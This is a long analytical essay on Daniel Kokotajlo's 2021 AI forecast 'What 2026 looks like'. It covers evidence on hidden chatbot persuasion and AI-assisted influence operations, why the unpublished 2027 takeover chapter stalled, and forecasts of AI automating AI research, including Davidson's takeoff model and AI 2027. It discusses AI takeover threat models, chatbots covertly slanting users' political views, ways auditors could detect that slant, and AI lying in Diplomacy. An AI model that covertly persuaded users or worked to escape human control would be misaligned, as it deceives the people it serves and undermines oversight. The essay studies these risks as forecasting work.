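That is still only about a fifth of the effect of the open conversation. Participants whose earlier conversations had offered more openings heard the arguments more than twice as often as those with few, but they were no more persuaded. A few sentences inside an answer about something else probably have little effect. Users also became slightly more likely to see the assistant as biased, and less willing to recommend it or keep using it, so a company that did this could lose customers.

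The experiment is good evidence against the idea that a quiet change to a chatbot's instructions will soon convert its users. It is weaker evidence about the chatbot in the story, which learns from whether it has changed people's minds, whereas the assistant in the experiment only followed instructions. In the UK experiments, training methods raised persuasiveness by at most 51%. The same gain here would increase the effect from 0.034 to about 0.05, which is still tiny. But a chatbot trained as in the story might also learn better ways to bring up a subject, which neither team tested. On the other hand, Velez and colleagues deliberately chose an issue on which many Americans have no firm view, and they would expect smaller effects on a more polarised one. Their weekly surveys showed no clear sign that the effect was growing.

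They also disagree with Kokotajlo about how easy such a scheme would be to detect. They argue that hidden persuasion has to appear somewhere in the chatbot's answers, so auditors could ask the chatbot the same questions over time and look for a change. That should work for a campaign on one issue. The slight tilt Kokotajlo had in mind, spread over a user's whole history with the chatbot, would be harder to detect this way, although a broad political slant would give auditors more answers to compare.

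Opinion may not be the best target for a propagandist, and a system that learned only from opinion polls could miss what gets people to act. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026) reports experiments in which a conversation with an AI made participants 12.8 percentage points more likely to sign a real petition. The conversation's effect on their support for a petition did not predict its effect on whether they signed.

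### Influence operations and the 2026 midterms

Persuasive AI can directly affect the politics only of people who discuss politics with it. *What We Now Know About AI and Elections* (Bode and Groome, 2026) cites a Pew survey in which only 8% of US adults said they had used a chatbot for information about the 2026 election. It also describes research on chatbot logs in which people asked for facts, such as the date of an election, much more often than for advice on how to vote.

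Governments do use AI in covert propaganda, but the best recent example is rather different from the story. OpenAI's October 2026 report, *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations*, describes a Russian and an Iranian operation that used ChatGPT. The Russian operation ran a fake research centre in Latin America, mainly to damage Ukraine's reputation there. According to Antoniuk (2026), in *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT*, its operators used ChatGPT to forge leaked documents, but much of what the centre published was original research by local employees who apparently didn't know whom they worked for. The Iranian operation invented seven Western journalists and placed nearly 100 articles under their names, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI says Iran, Russia influence ops busted* (2026).

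The Russian operators used ChatGPT mainly to write reports to an unknown superior, according to the summary in Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Bans Russian and Iranian ChatGPT Accounts Behind "False Front" Influence Operations* (2026). OpenAI nevertheless rated the operation's impact Category 5, the highest rating it had given any operation it had disrupted. By contrast, in *disrupting malicious uses of ai tech and tariffs*, OpenAI rated a China-linked campaign Category One because the campaign's posts stayed on one platform and mostly attracted little or no attention.

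The more successful operation relied heavily on human employees and a believable front organisation, whereas Kokotajlo had expected language models to help mainly by producing propaganda cheaply in bulk. Two operations are too few to show whether he was right, and OpenAI sees only what people do with its own models. Some of the evidence of success also comes from the operators' reports to their superior, whom they had reason to impress.

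Chatbots can also spread propaganda without their makers intending it. Shortly before the midterms, a Russia-linked fake video accused James Talarico, a Democratic candidate for the Senate in Texas, of misconduct. AI tools from Google and Microsoft repeated its false claims, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *AI Chatbots Could Lend Influence Campaigns New Credibility*. These claims came from outsiders, whereas in the story companies train their own chatbots to promote the views they favour.

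Campaigns themselves took up AI in 2026. *How AI muddies the waters ahead of U.S. midterm elections?* (2026), from China's state news agency Xinhua, cites figures from the Wesleyan Media Project, which tracks political advertising. By October the project had found 220 AI-generated advertisements worth more than $137 million, compared with $50,000 in the 2024 election cycle. On those figures, heavy use by campaigns came about two years later than in Kokotajlo's story. The figures don't show whether campaigns trained the AI on changes in voters' opinions or whether the advertisements worked.

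None of this rules out a small, unnoticed effect. If a third of voters used an assistant whose hidden slant won over one in every hundred of its users, the side it favoured would gain about a third of a percentage point, which could decide a very close election. Observers would have little chance of seeing that in the results. Even with random assignment and about 2,600 people in the final survey, Velez and colleagues could only narrow the effect of hidden persuasion on their hypothetical vote to between a loss of 1.6 points and a gain of 3.7.

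## Why the story stopped at the end of 2026

Kokotajlo published the chapters for 2022 to 2026 as a first part but never published the rest, and he has explained why several times. In 2022, his main reason was the difficulty of writing about an AI takeover, in which AI systems gain control that people cannot take back. In 2025, he gave more weight to the automation of AI research.

### The unpublished 2027 chapter

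Kokotajlo gave the most detailed explanation in a comment below *What 2026 looks like*. He probably wrote it in December 2022, since he discusses the public's reaction to ChatGPT, which came out on 30 November, and in a follow-up treats the models of December 2022 as current.

He wrote that in 2021 he had thought advanced AI was as likely as not to arrive by about 2029. As he worked through the story year by year, a takeover came to look imminent, so it happened in his unfinished draft of the 2027 chapter. He found takeover "difficult and confusing" to write about and wanted to publish the finished chapters first. He never finished the one for 2027.

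Takeoff also began in 2027, but he "hadn't written much about that part". He guessed that takeoff would have led to a singularity in 2028 or 2029, though later in the same comment he gave the range as 2027 to 2029. He gave Dyson swarms, vast numbers of solar collectors orbiting the sun, as an example of what a singularity would bring.

"Takeoff" refers to the speed of AI progress, and "takeover" to who is in control. Kokotajlo's draft seems to have covered the takeover but left out most of the research. If so, he had not described the full handover of research to AI even in private.

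Kokotajlo's later remarks complicate this a little. In April 2025, introducing AI 2027, which he wrote with Lifland and colleagues, he wrote that he had intended to continue the original story to artificial general intelligence (AGI) and beyond but had "chickened out". On the Dwarkesh Podcast that month, he said the story "was not supposed to end in 2026". He said he lost his nerve at 2027 because "the automation loop was starting to take off", meaning that AI was beginning to build better AI, and he found it all so confusing and uncertain that he basically deleted the last chapter.

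So the draft, or at least his plan for it, probably included the beginnings of research automation. But the 2022 comment is probably better evidence of what he had written down. He made it about 16 months after publishing the story, whereas the podcast came nearly four years after, when he had just finished a scenario centred on the automation loop. By "deleted" he may have meant only that he cut the draft from the post, because in 2022 he described its contents in the present tense, as though he still had it.

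The August 2021 post confirms that he planned to continue and that human extinction was one of the endings he had in mind, but its body gives no median timeline and doesn't mention a draft of 2027. Some details fit a takeover soon after 2026. In the 2023 chapter, almost half of the people in the AI risk community think that a point of no return will probably come by 2030. At the end of the 2026 chapter, chatbots tell users that some things are painful for them and that the system is rigged, and nobody can convince others that they know what the chatbots really want. A reader who expected a takeover in the next chapter would find this ominous, but other readers could just as easily take it as satire about online politics.

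ChatGPT may have affected Kokotajlo's memory of what he had expected, and no outsider can check that memory against the draft. But he does not seem to have overstated his foresight. He said his timelines had become somewhat shorter since 2021, which attributes a more cautious view to his earlier self. When a reader suggested that his predictions for 2022 had been slightly too optimistic about the technology, he admitted that he had expected better public models by December 2022. He also could not have known in 2022 how 2027 would turn out.

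### Four possible reasons

Kokotajlo's later statements show that he expected AI to do research inside developers, though "What 2026 Looks Like" includes almost nothing about it. In the continuation he described in 2022, takeoff begins. The published chapters alone don't establish whether he expected it.

Kokotajlo may still have expected AI to make little difference to the pace of research before 2027, judging from the 2025 chapter, where algorithms and hardware improve gradually. But in January 2023 he tentatively adopted figures from Tom Davidson's model of AI takeoff that put a fair amount of research automation into the story's 2026, which is some evidence against this reading.

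Convenience alone doesn't explain why the story paused at the end of 2026, because Kokotajlo said that the next chapter was giving him trouble. He documented the pause himself in both the original post and his 2022 comment, and it explains why he published an incomplete story.

Kokotajlo's job at OpenAI explains some of the later delay. According to *Introducing AI 2027*, an Astral Codex Ten post by the scenario's co-author Scott Alexander, OpenAI hired him about a year after the story came out, and he could not speculate as freely in public while he worked there. He left in mid-2024. The job does not explain why he didn't publish the 2027 chapter in the year or so before he was hired.

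On the podcast, he also gave uncertainty as a reason for stopping. 2027 was harder to forecast because AI would begin to change the trends he had been extrapolating. Forecasts always become less certain the further ahead they go, and that alone had not stopped him in the earlier chapters.

His own figures can show how quickly this becomes a problem. In the story, the computing power needed to train a given model falls tenfold in five years. If AI makes algorithmic progress m times faster, then one year reduces the requirement by a factor of:

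10^(m/5)

With no help from AI (m = 1), the factor is about 1.6. It is about 2.5 if AI doubles the pace of progress (m = 2) and about 100 if AI makes progress ten times faster (m = 10). A writer who can't tell whether m will be 2 or 10 has little idea what the next year's models will be like. Those models will also do research, so an error in m carries over into its next value.

Kokotajlo and colleagues describe the same difficulty in AI 2027. Up to the end of 2026, they relied heavily on extending straight-line trends in computing power, algorithms and test scores. From 2027, those trends stop being straight because of AI's effect on research. In their scenario, AI goes from being able to do most of a research engineer's job to surpassing all humans at every task in one year. They thought this might plausibly happen up to about five times faster or slower, which gives a range from about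 ten weeks to five years. Someone writing a story year by year would have to decide whether the whole change was over by mid-March or whether 2027 was a fairly ordinary year.

In a 2026 interview with Collier, Kokotajlo compared the two stories by the number of technological changes each had to predict. The 2021 story went from models that predict text to models that generate it, then to chain of thought and agents. AI 2027 covered less time but added large groups of agents working together, AI systems that keep learning while in use, completely new designs and an intelligence explosion. He therefore thought people should generally expect AI 2027 to be harder to get right. The 2021 story's 2027 chapter would have been the first to cover several of these changes at once.

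The last possible reason is that nobody yet had a good model of how AI would speed up AI research. Kokotajlo could use Ajeya Cotra's forecast for the cost of training, but he had no comparable work on takeoff, which Shlegeris had also found hard to write about. This reason is inferred, because Kokotajlo has not said he stopped for lack of a model. He also wrote at length about propaganda without a model of it. A model of AI research would probably have helped him choose dates and speeds, but it wouldn't have helped him work out how AI systems take control from people, which he said he was struggling to write.

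### Could the AI of 2026 speed up research?

Kokotajlo thought the published chapters already pointed to what came next. In his 2022 comment, he challenged readers to name an ability crucial for speeding up AI research, or for a takeover, that the AI in the story doesn't show "at least in some weak but rapidly-strengthening form".

The story gives only indirect evidence that AI can code. AI can presumably write at least simple programs by 2026, when people's hopes for GPT-3 have come true, but nothing in the story shows how fast this ability is improving. A sceptic could cite the Christian coalition's buggy software as evidence that AI is still weak at coding. But Codex existed before Kokotajlo published the story, and he expected models to keep improving. It would be unreasonable to treat coding as the missing ability just because he wrote so little about it.

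Research also requires somebody to set up experiments, watch them run and work out why some fail. Kokotajlo and colleagues later called designing and implementing experiments "research engineering", and the published chapters of the 2021 story show no AI with this ability. The interpretability project might at most have produced a system that analysed results. An assistant that can search the web and place an order could perhaps start a training run too. Diagnosing a failed run is much harder, because the model may have learned the wrong thing even though the program finished without an error message.

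Kokotajlo has a good case on long tasks. The models lose track of their own notes in 2024, play whole games of Diplomacy in 2025 and do serious economic work in 2026. However, the story gives no figures for how long these tasks would take a person. A game also has fixed rules and a clear winner, whereas researchers often have to decide whether a disappointing project is worth another month. In the 2025 chapter, AI experts are also trying to improve "online learning", so that systems can learn from new experience as they work. This would help an AI on a project lasting weeks, but Kokotajlo doesn't describe how well the effort succeeds.

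The story's bureaucracies show a weak form of the coordination that a team of AI researchers would need, and it improves once developers train the parts together in 2025. The main difference is scale, because a shopping assistant has only a few specialised components, while the research team would have thousands of agents sharing code, results and limited computing power. Kokotajlo told Collier that the move to really large bureaucracies belonged to AI 2027.

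Research taste is the clearest gap. The AI systems of 2025 offer almost no useful ideas about alignment, and Kokotajlo doesn't return to the subject in the section on 2026. Bigger models and more training might have improved their judgement by then, but a reader has to assume that.

Alignment may have been an unusually hard test, because ideas about it are much harder to check than new bureaucracy designs. The models in the story could therefore be poor at alignment research but somewhat better at making AI more capable, which would be an unpleasant combination. Kokotajlo's chapters don't give an example of this either.

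Whether the lack of taste defeats his argument depends on how much acceleration he had in mind. If AI can do a share s of the work and makes that share k times faster, while people do the rest at the old speed, research as a whole speeds up by a factor of:

1 / (1 − s + s/k)

If AI does half the research work ten times faster, research as a whole goes about 1.8 times as fast, and at that share even infinitely fast AI could at most double the speed of research. If AI does nine-tenths of the work ten times faster, research goes about 5.3 times as fast. A developer could get these gains while people still chose every experiment. But a full handover would require AI to make those choices too, and the story gives little reason to think it could do so by the end of 2026.

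Kokotajlo has a stronger case for the abilities that matter in a takeover. The AI systems in his story persuade voters, lie to opponents in Diplomacy, know how developers trained them and talk with hundreds of millions of people. They don't hack into computers, which would help an AI trying to escape human control, but they have most of what a takeover would need politically. This may be why he could reach a takeover in his draft after writing so little about research. That explanation would also fit his 2020 essay on persuasion tools.

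### Readers who expected AI decades later

One reader who replied to the 2022 comment expected AGI in the mid-2030s and the larger effects of a singularity in the 2050s or 2060s. The reader was 99.9999% sure that nobody would build a Dyson swarm within eight years, because it would need technology close to breaking the laws of physics and an enormous amount of government money.

Kokotajlo answered that self-copying machines would need only a small initial investment. He asked whether the reader had other disagreements, ideally about events up to 2026. The reader replied that things escalated too fast and that the AI's plans seemed to have to work perfectly the first time, which Kokotajlo denied. He cited a paper on dismantling the planet Mercury for raw material. He recalled that this took 30 years if the machines doubled in number every five years, so he thought it might take three years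 if they doubled every six months. The reader conceded that such machines might be more capable than they had assumed, and other users then argued about heat and solar power.

This exchange barely tested Kokotajlo's challenge. He had asked what AI would still lack at the end of 2026, but the reader objected to what a far more advanced AI might build later. Research taste would have been a better answer, and Kokotajlo himself had given the evidence for it.

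The reader expected advanced AI sooner than the people who worried Kokotajlo most. He thought many readers who expected it to take more than 20 years had found the story about right without noticing how close it came to disaster. He argued that if the story's events of 2026 happened in real life, they would be strong evidence that something extreme was about to follow, so someone who expected AGI in the 2040s should have either objected to the published chapters or shortened their timeline.

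In the story, AI's economic effects are still modest in 2026, and Kokotajlo compares the new products to the internet. A reader could easily accept this and assume that 2027 would be similar. Kokotajlo disagreed, but he left out the chapter that would have shown how much.

Those readers could consistently have thought that AI could learn to run errands, play Diplomacy and argue about politics by 2026, yet need another 20 years to become good at research. Kokotajlo thought the gap between those skills and research was small. If both sides found the chapters for 2022 to 2026 about equally plausible, the chapters' accuracy cannot show which side was right about 2027.

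## How AI research by AI became central to the author's forecasts, 2022 to 2024

After publishing the 2021 story, Kokotajlo kept writing scenarios in private. Other people published scenarios modeled on his, and they too had to decide how much AI would help build AI.

Marius Hobbhahn, who later co-founded the safety lab Apollo Research, wrote *The next decades might be wild* (2022) to work out what life would be like if transformative AI arrived around 2036. In his scenario, AI writes a growing share of the code for new AI systems in the years up to 2030. It also generates and selects their training data and adjusts their training settings, while people supervise and understand the process less. Before the decade ends, AI writes more than 90% of all code, and people check it only occasionally. In the 2030s, scientific AI systems choose their own research projects, and other AI systems oversee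 them.

In Hobbhahn's scenario, AI has taken over most coding by 2030, a far larger role than it has in Kokotajlo's five chapters. In April 2023 Hobbhahn added a note saying that even this forecast was too slow. He now expected many of the developments he had placed in the 2030s to happen before 2030, and in his median world an AI would effectively run a company like Google. Google is an AI developer, so this comes close to a full handover to AI.

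*What 2025 looks like* (Ruby, 2023) covered only three years because Ruby, who worked on the LessWrong site, didn't feel able to imagine anything further ahead. In the story, language models make top software engineers 20% to 50% more productive in 2024. AI tools also help alignment researchers, who get 130% more done that year than the year before. GPT-6 comes out in early 2025 and answers people's email, does their shopping and helps write more than half of all academic papers.

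In a comment on *What 2025 looks like*, Kokotajlo praised the story but asked why the singularity had not happened by the end of 2025. He guessed that the story's GPT-6 was good at many things but not at speeding up AI research, and asked why. Ruby, who wrote the story, admitted to feeling some tension about this while writing the ending, given how capable GPT-6 was. Much the same question applies to Kokotajlo's own chapter for 2026.

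He suggested that Ruby visit a website, takeoffspeeds.com, and change the inputs until the graph looked like the story. The research group Epoch AI had built the site to let people experiment with a new model by Tom Davidson of Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation. Epoch AI describes the site in *An Interactive Model of AI Takeoff Speeds*.

### How Davidson's model works

In *What a Compute-Centric Framework Says About Takeoff Speeds* (2023), Davidson estimated how long it would take to get from AI that could readily do 20% of the world's cognitive tasks, weighted by their economic value in 2020, to AI that could do all of them. Kokotajlo was among those who gave him feedback.

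Davidson measures progress by the "effective compute" in the largest training run:

effective compute = software × computation per dollar × dollars spent

"Software" means the quality of the algorithms. If it doubles, a developer gets the same result with half the computation. Algorithms and hardware improve at a steady rate in the 2021 story, but in Davidson's model AI's abilities affect how fast both improve.

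Davidson divides research into tasks. As effective compute grows, AI can do a larger share of them, x, and people can concentrate on the rest. If AI only matches what people used to produce on its share, the work done in a year rises by a factor of 1/(1−x). It can rise further because a developer can run many more AI workers than it could hire people, but the tasks that still need people then hold everything up. With Davidson's best guess for how badly they do so, the boost b lies in this range:

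1/(1−x) ≤ b ≤ 1/(1−x)³

If AI does 20% of the tasks, research goes 1.25 to about 2 times as fast. At 50%, it goes 2 to 8 times as fast, and at 75%, it goes 4 to 64 times as fast.

Software also gets harder to improve. From past data, Davidson estimated that each doubling of all the research ever done on it produces about 1.25 doublings in its quality. Let R be that accumulated research and h the amount that people would add in a year without AI. Then:

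annual growth of software = 1.25 × b × h / R

Suppose R is 100 units and people add 25 a year. Without AI, software improves by about 31% a year and doubles in 2.2 years. If AI then takes over half the tasks and b is 2, the rate rises to about 62% and the doubling time falls to 1.1 years. But R then grows by 50 units a year and reaches 200 after two years. If AI has not taken over any more tasks by then and the developer has not hired anyone, software again improves by about 31% a year.

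A single step of automation therefore speeds up progress only temporarily. For progress to keep accelerating, the better software has to enable more automation, or more AI workers, quickly enough to make up for the harder problems.

In the extreme case, AI does all the research, and a developer can run twice as many AI researchers on the same chips whenever software doubles in quality. If each doubling of R produces 1.25 doublings of software, it multiplies the number of researchers by about 2.4 (2^1.25). The next doubling of R takes twice as much work, but with 2.4 times as many researchers it takes only about 84% as long as the last one, and the one after that is quicker still. If each doubling of R produced only 0.8 doublings of software, each would take about 15% longer than the last, and progress would slow.

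So a great deal depends on whether the true figure is above or below one. Davidson got 1.25 partly from an estimate of research spending that he called "shaky". He also warned that a shortage of computing power for experiments might hold up research, however many AI researchers there were. He still thought it more likely than not that software progress alone would keep accelerating once AI could do every cognitive task.

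Davidson's best guess was that AI able to do all cognitive tasks would need 10,000 times as much effective compute as AI able to do 20% of them. With his preferred inputs, the transition takes about 12 years if AI gives no help and about five if it does. The median across 10,000 simulations with varying inputs was three years. He expected superintelligence less than a year after the transition. Scott Alexander, in *Davidson on takeoff speeds*, compared this to skiing down Mount Everest, since a slope can be continuous and still terrifying.

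Davidson's median year for AI that could do all cognitive work was 2043, or about 2034 when he assumed that training such an AI would take far less computation. Kokotajlo's earlier date came largely from his belief that the computing requirement was low, not from Davidson's model. He could still use the model's feedback loop between AI's abilities and the pace of research, and change its numbers.

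The model would have helped less with the takeover in his 2027 draft because, according to Davidson, it could not predict when AI would become superhuman at persuasion or deception.

### Three forecasters and three dates

In November 2023, when Kokotajlo was working at OpenAI, Habryka published *AI Timelines*, a three-hour written conversation between Kokotajlo, Ajeya Cotra of Open Philanthropy and Ege Erdil of Epoch. Habryka asked when AI would be able to replace 99% of the jobs that were then fully remote. Kokotajlo's median estimate was four years, Cotra's was 13 and Erdil's was 40.

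Habryka also asked Kokotajlo how he accounted for AI speeding up research. Kokotajlo answered that when only Cotra's model existed, he had made his own "scrappy guess" at how to adjust it, and that by then he mostly went with Davidson's model. He didn't give the guess or say when he made it, and a rough adjustment to a date doesn't describe what AI does in a lab each year.

In the same answer he gave such a description, in three phases. In the first, already under way, Copilot and ChatGPT helped engineers work slightly faster. In the second, every researcher at a lab would have a team of virtual engineers that worked at ten times human speed and sometimes made "dumb mistakes". In the third, the equivalent of a million AutoGPTs would do AI research across several datacentres, 10 to 100 times faster than humans, who would watch from the sidelines. AutoGPT was a 2023 program that let a language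 model pursue a goal by repeatedly prompting itself, much like a bureaucracy in the 2021 story.

The virtual engineers do the coding while people still choose the experiments. With the million agents, those people only watch, which is very close to a full handover to AI. Kokotajlo did not explain here how a lab would get from the first arrangement to the second, or why its staff would agree to it.

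### Ten times faster?

Kokotajlo thought the virtual engineers were not far off. GPT-4 was already fairly good at coding, and he doubted that getting from there to a remote engineer who thought at ten times human speed would take ten years or 10,000 times more training computation. He worked on a team at OpenAI that was trying to make models more capable, and he estimated that such engineers could speed up the team's work, and most of the company's research, about tenfold.

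Habryka wondered whether engineers would help so much, since he thought most recent progress had come from spending more on computation. Kokotajlo replied that roughly half had come from better algorithms, and that plenty of improvements remained. He clarified that only algorithmic progress would be ten times faster, because the engineers could do little to get OpenAI more chips. If algorithms and computation each accounted for half of progress, overall progress would be about 5.5 times as fast (0.5 × 10 + 0.5). All three forecasters accepted that better algorithms had been doubling effective compute about once a year. Ten times that pace would be ten doublings a year, or roughly a thousandfold increase.

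That is a very large effect for AI engineers if people still choose the experiments. In Davidson's formula, a tenfold boost requires AI to do 90% of the research tasks if it only matches human output on them, and about 54% even with unlimited AI workers. Kokotajlo's estimate carries some weight because he had seen how research at OpenAI worked, but he was reluctant to discuss the details and outsiders couldn't check it. He seems to have become more cautious by 2025, when he and Lifland supposed that much faster coding would bring only about half that gain.

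Cotra thought the bar for a tenfold speed-up was higher than he did. She expected a smaller gain from the first AI that seemed to do an OpenAI engineer's job. She thought the tenfold gain would come after people had reorganised their work around the AI and it had helped to improve itself, and that a hundredfold gain might follow. Since 2020 she had repeatedly expected impressive abilities in the lab to turn into something valuable sooner than they did.

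Kokotajlo conceded part of this, saying he had been wrong to assume that at least one lab would take the fastest route to advanced AI "with gusto". But he thought Cotra's evidence came from products for the general public, which take years of adjustment and have to find customers. He argued that a lab could put AIs to work as engineers on its own research much sooner. He added that by the time they were good enough, AI could do much of the tedious work of fitting them in.

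This is a good argument about adoption but a less convincing one about ability. A lab's staff can put up with an awkward tool, but not with one that makes mistakes they don't notice.

Cotra also pointed out that the models of 2023 were bad at learning new things from a few examples, whereas people evolved to hunt antelope but can learn to run companies. She expected the AI that replaced OpenAI's engineers to be more like a grizzly bear, which is born with an instinct for catching salmon. Training would give it excellent instincts for coding but leave awkward gaps elsewhere, and filling them would take bigger models or more work.

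Cotra thought those gaps would delay automated research but did not rule it out, since developers could train AI for that job. She had begun to think that she should "just be obsessed with" forecasting when AI would replace research engineers, because progress would be very fast from then on. Kokotajlo agreed. The two therefore expected similar events and differed mainly over how long each step would take. Cotra gave about a 25% chance that the world would move at least as fast as Kokotajlo's median.

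### Why Erdil expected decades

Erdil accepted much less of this view. He expected AI in the early 2030s to greatly help engineers but not do their whole job. It might lose track during long reasoning, fail to find out why complicated code ran slowly, or have poor intuitions about which research directions were promising.

Kokotajlo answered that AI already had all these faults and would lose them within a few years. He also denied that they would block progress in the meantime, because even AI without research taste could speed it up substantially by doing the engineering. That helps explain why the useless alignment ideas in his 2025 chapter had not made him doubt that takeoff was near. It doesn't fully account for the million agents, though, because they have to decide what to study, which takes research taste.

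The larger disagreement was about how far to trust models like Davidson's. Erdil gave a 50% chance that in 30 years he would judge Davidson's model to have captured all or most of the relevant considerations. If he had been sure of that, he would have given roughly the same dates as Cotra. But if the model was badly wrong, he saw no other clear path to general AI and expected it to arrive much later.

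Erdil and Cotra both thought Kokotajlo hadn't allowed enough for Hofstadter's law, the joke that everything takes longer than you expect, even when you take Hofstadter's law into account. Kokotajlo was willing to add about three years for it, but not to stretch his whole forecast. He thought the law applies to plans, where someone imagines a series of steps and forgets what can go wrong, but not to trends. People extrapolating computer prices, for example, don't halve the slope to allow for bad luck.

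But he admitted that the scenarios with the earliest dates looked more like plans. He could easily imagine advanced AI in 2025, so he doubled the wait, which is partly how he arrived at 2027. His three phases are also imagined steps. Davidson's curves can help estimate how fast research would go if AI did half the tasks, but someone still has to judge when AI will be able to do them.

Kokotajlo and Erdil later discussed a bet that would test this more directly. Kokotajlo is a philosopher by training and doesn't code, but he had many ideas for machine learning experiments. He asked when AI assistants would be able to build and run most of them for him while he designed the experiments and interpreted the results. He thought this would probably happen within four years, and he understood Erdil to think it probably wouldn't happen within 15.

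### A handover in four sentences

Near the end of the conversation, Kokotajlo sketched a scenario in six stages. For each stage, he asked the others how likely they would think AGI was by 2027 if they had seen events unfold that far.

| Stage | What happens | Kokotajlo | Cotra | Erdil |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | The world of late 2023 | 50% | 20% | 6% |
| Early 2024 | A model better than GPT-4 can operate a keyboard and mouse | 50% | 28% | 6% |
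| Mid-2024 | It becomes a general assistant that writes and debugs code | 65% | 37% | 12% |
| Early 2025 | A bigger model plays some games decently at the first try | 70% | 50% | 15% |
| Mid-2025 | AI roughly doubles the productivity of researchers at labs | 90% | 75% | 30% |
| Early 2026 | AI does nearly all the research at its developer | 95% | 87% | 95% |
| Mid-2026 | Superintelligence | 100% | 100% | 100% |

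In four sentences, Kokotajlo described an early 2026 stage in which AI takes over AI research, a point the 2021 story never reaches. The developer releases a new model that refuses to help the public with machine learning research. According to leaks, it is doing basically all of that research inside the company. The company's staff watch the results improve, make suggestions and try to understand the experiments the model is running.

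Kokotajlo's estimate of the chance of AGI by 2027 rose most at the stage where AI only doubled researchers' productivity, before it did nearly all the research. He considered the outcome nearly settled once AI was that useful. Erdil's estimate was only 30% at that stage, then jumped to 95% at the next. Seeing AI do nearly all the research multiplied his odds by about 44, but only about doubled the odds for the other two.

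The jump came partly from Erdil reading "all the work" as everything involved in running a lab, which he could hardly imagine AI doing without already being AGI. If AI was doing only the research and people were still managing it, he would be far below 95% and might not change his estimate at all. The sketch was too short to make clear who was in charge. Erdil also predicted that people would later struggle to agree on whether the stages had happened.

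Early in 2025, a reader who reviewed the conversation wrote that Kokotajlo looked somewhat too aggressive about 2024. Kokotajlo replied that the scenario had been "genuinely just a thought experiment", meant to make people say what evidence would change their minds. His median for AGI had been 2027, about a year later than in the scenario. Grading the six stages as his forecast would therefore be unfair, although he clearly did not think them far-fetched.

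In the same discussion, Cotra said that if AI could already book meetings and do people's shopping, she would take that as evidence for earlier dates. Kokotajlo pointed out that the 2021 story had such assistants working only in 2026. He believed that in 2021 he had already expected them to arrive a year or two before superintelligence. He reasoned that a company with a popular assistant on the market for two years should be able to make a better version that "dramatically speeds up their R&D".

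That connects the assistants in the 2026 chapter to the takeoff he had planned for 2027. It fits what he wrote in 2022 about the unpublished draft, but he was recalling his reasoning more than three years later, and none of it is in the story. A popular assistant would also give a company money and user data even if it were bad at research.

By then he expected AI to look capable of research some time before it was. He thought that by the end of 2025 it would probably do very well on tests of research engineering and write machine learning papers by itself. The papers would be buggy and mostly unimportant, and a lab would not seriously consider giving such a system control of its chips. Perhaps two years later, AI would be able to do the work reliably.

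### Writing all the way to superintelligence

In early 2024, a group that included Eli Lifland ran a workshop based on the 2021 story and the conversation with Cotra and Erdil. According to *Scenario forecasting workshop materials and learnings*, each participant wrote a five-stage scenario running from the present to superintelligence, then discussed and revised it in a group of three. For each stage, participants asked how their forecasts would change if they had seen the scenario come true up to that point.

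Nearly all of the 23 people who gave feedback said the workshop was a good use of their time. They generally found the writing more valuable than the discussion, and Kokotajlo said the same of several similar exercises he and others ran. Lifland thought the workshop had worked mostly by getting people to do something they already wanted to do.

Romeo Dean helped run a modified version for a student group on AI safety. Participants forecast the following January's scores on seven AI benchmarks instead of estimating how likely superintelligence or disaster would be by the end of each scenario. One of the benchmarks was SWE-bench, which tests whether AI can fix problems in real software. The organisers thought seven was too many for the time available, but forecasts of scores can at least be checked later. Lifland and Dean both went on to write AI 2027 with Kokotajlo.

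Everyone at the first workshop had to cover the period that Kokotajlo had left unfinished in 2021. They also had to write toward an ending they knew in advance, which he had warned against then. Participants could choose the date and the route, but every scenario had to reach superintelligence, and someone or something in it had to do the research that led there.

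## How AI 2027 wrote out the handover inside a developer

Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025), in *AI 2027*, gave that job to the AI systems of OpenBrain, a fictional American company three to nine months ahead of its rivals. They wrote the scenario one period at a time, as Kokotajlo had written the 2021 story, until they reached an ending. Then they scrapped that draft and started again. They also ran about 25 tabletop exercises and received comments from more than 100 people.

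In late 2025, OpenBrain is building the world's biggest datacentres and decides to focus on AI that can speed up AI research. It is racing its American competitors and DeepCent, a fictional Chinese company, and the more of its own research it can automate, the faster it can go. Nobody in the 2021 story makes a decision like this; the developers there teach AI to play Diplomacy and then sell assistants.

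OpenBrain's next model, Agent-1, is good at many things but great at helping with AI research. This is partly because the company aims for those skills and has large codebases of its own to train on.

### What the multiplier measures

By early 2026, AI helps OpenBrain make as much algorithmic progress in one week as it would otherwise make in a week and a half, so its AI R&D progress multiplier is 1.5.

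The multiplier covers only progress in algorithms, the methods that turn computing power into ability. It leaves out gains from using more chips, which Kokotajlo and colleagues estimate make up about half of all AI progress. It includes the time experiments take to run, so a tool that halved the time researchers spend writing code would produce a multiplier well below two.

Kokotajlo and Lifland give a stricter definition of the multiplier in the takeoff supplement. They imagine two versions of the same developer, neither of which can add much computing power. One uses its latest AI to improve its algorithms, while the other can use AI only in fixed roles, for example as the subject of an experiment. If the second needs N weeks to match one week of the first's progress, the multiplier is N. They assume that the second developer's staff keeps growing on its earlier trend, so that a company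 can't raise its multiplier by firing people.

If algorithms account for half of normal progress and the supply of chips grows as usual, then:

overall speed-up = 0.5 × multiplier + 0.5

The table applies this formula to the multipliers in the scenario.

| Date in the scenario | OpenBrain's AI | Multiplier | Overall speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early 2026 | Agent-1 | 1.5 | 1.25 |
| End of 2026 | Latest Agent-1 | 2 | 1.5 |
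| January 2027 | Agent-2 | 3 | 2 |
| March 2027 | Agent-3 | 4 | 2.5 |
| June 2027 | Improved Agent-3 | 10 | 5.5 |
| August 2027 | Between Agent-3 and Agent-4 | 25 | 13 |
| September 2027 | Agent-4 | 50 | 25.5 |

The multiplier compares AI's speed with that of people working on the same problem, so it can be very high while the total gain stays limited. Suppose the cost of training a model as good as GPT-4 has halved every year with human researchers. At a multiplier of 100, the next halving takes 365/100 = 3.65 days. This can't go on for long, because the remaining improvements get harder to find and eventually run out. If people would have taken five to ten years to reach that point, the AI takes 18.25 to 36.5 days. By then the cost has fallen by a factor of 32 to about 1,000.

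### Could Agent-1 make research 50% faster?

Agent-1 knows practically every programming language and solves well-specified coding problems very quickly. But it is bad at long tasks, even simple ones, such as beating a video game it hasn't played before. Kokotajlo and colleagues compare it to a "scatterbrained employee who thrives under careful management". Researchers at OpenBrain still spend time deciding what to do, dividing the work into small pieces and checking the results.

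A multiplier of 1.5 means that AI has removed a third of the time research takes, including the time spent waiting for experiments. If coding took half of that time, Agent-1 would have to make it three times as fast:

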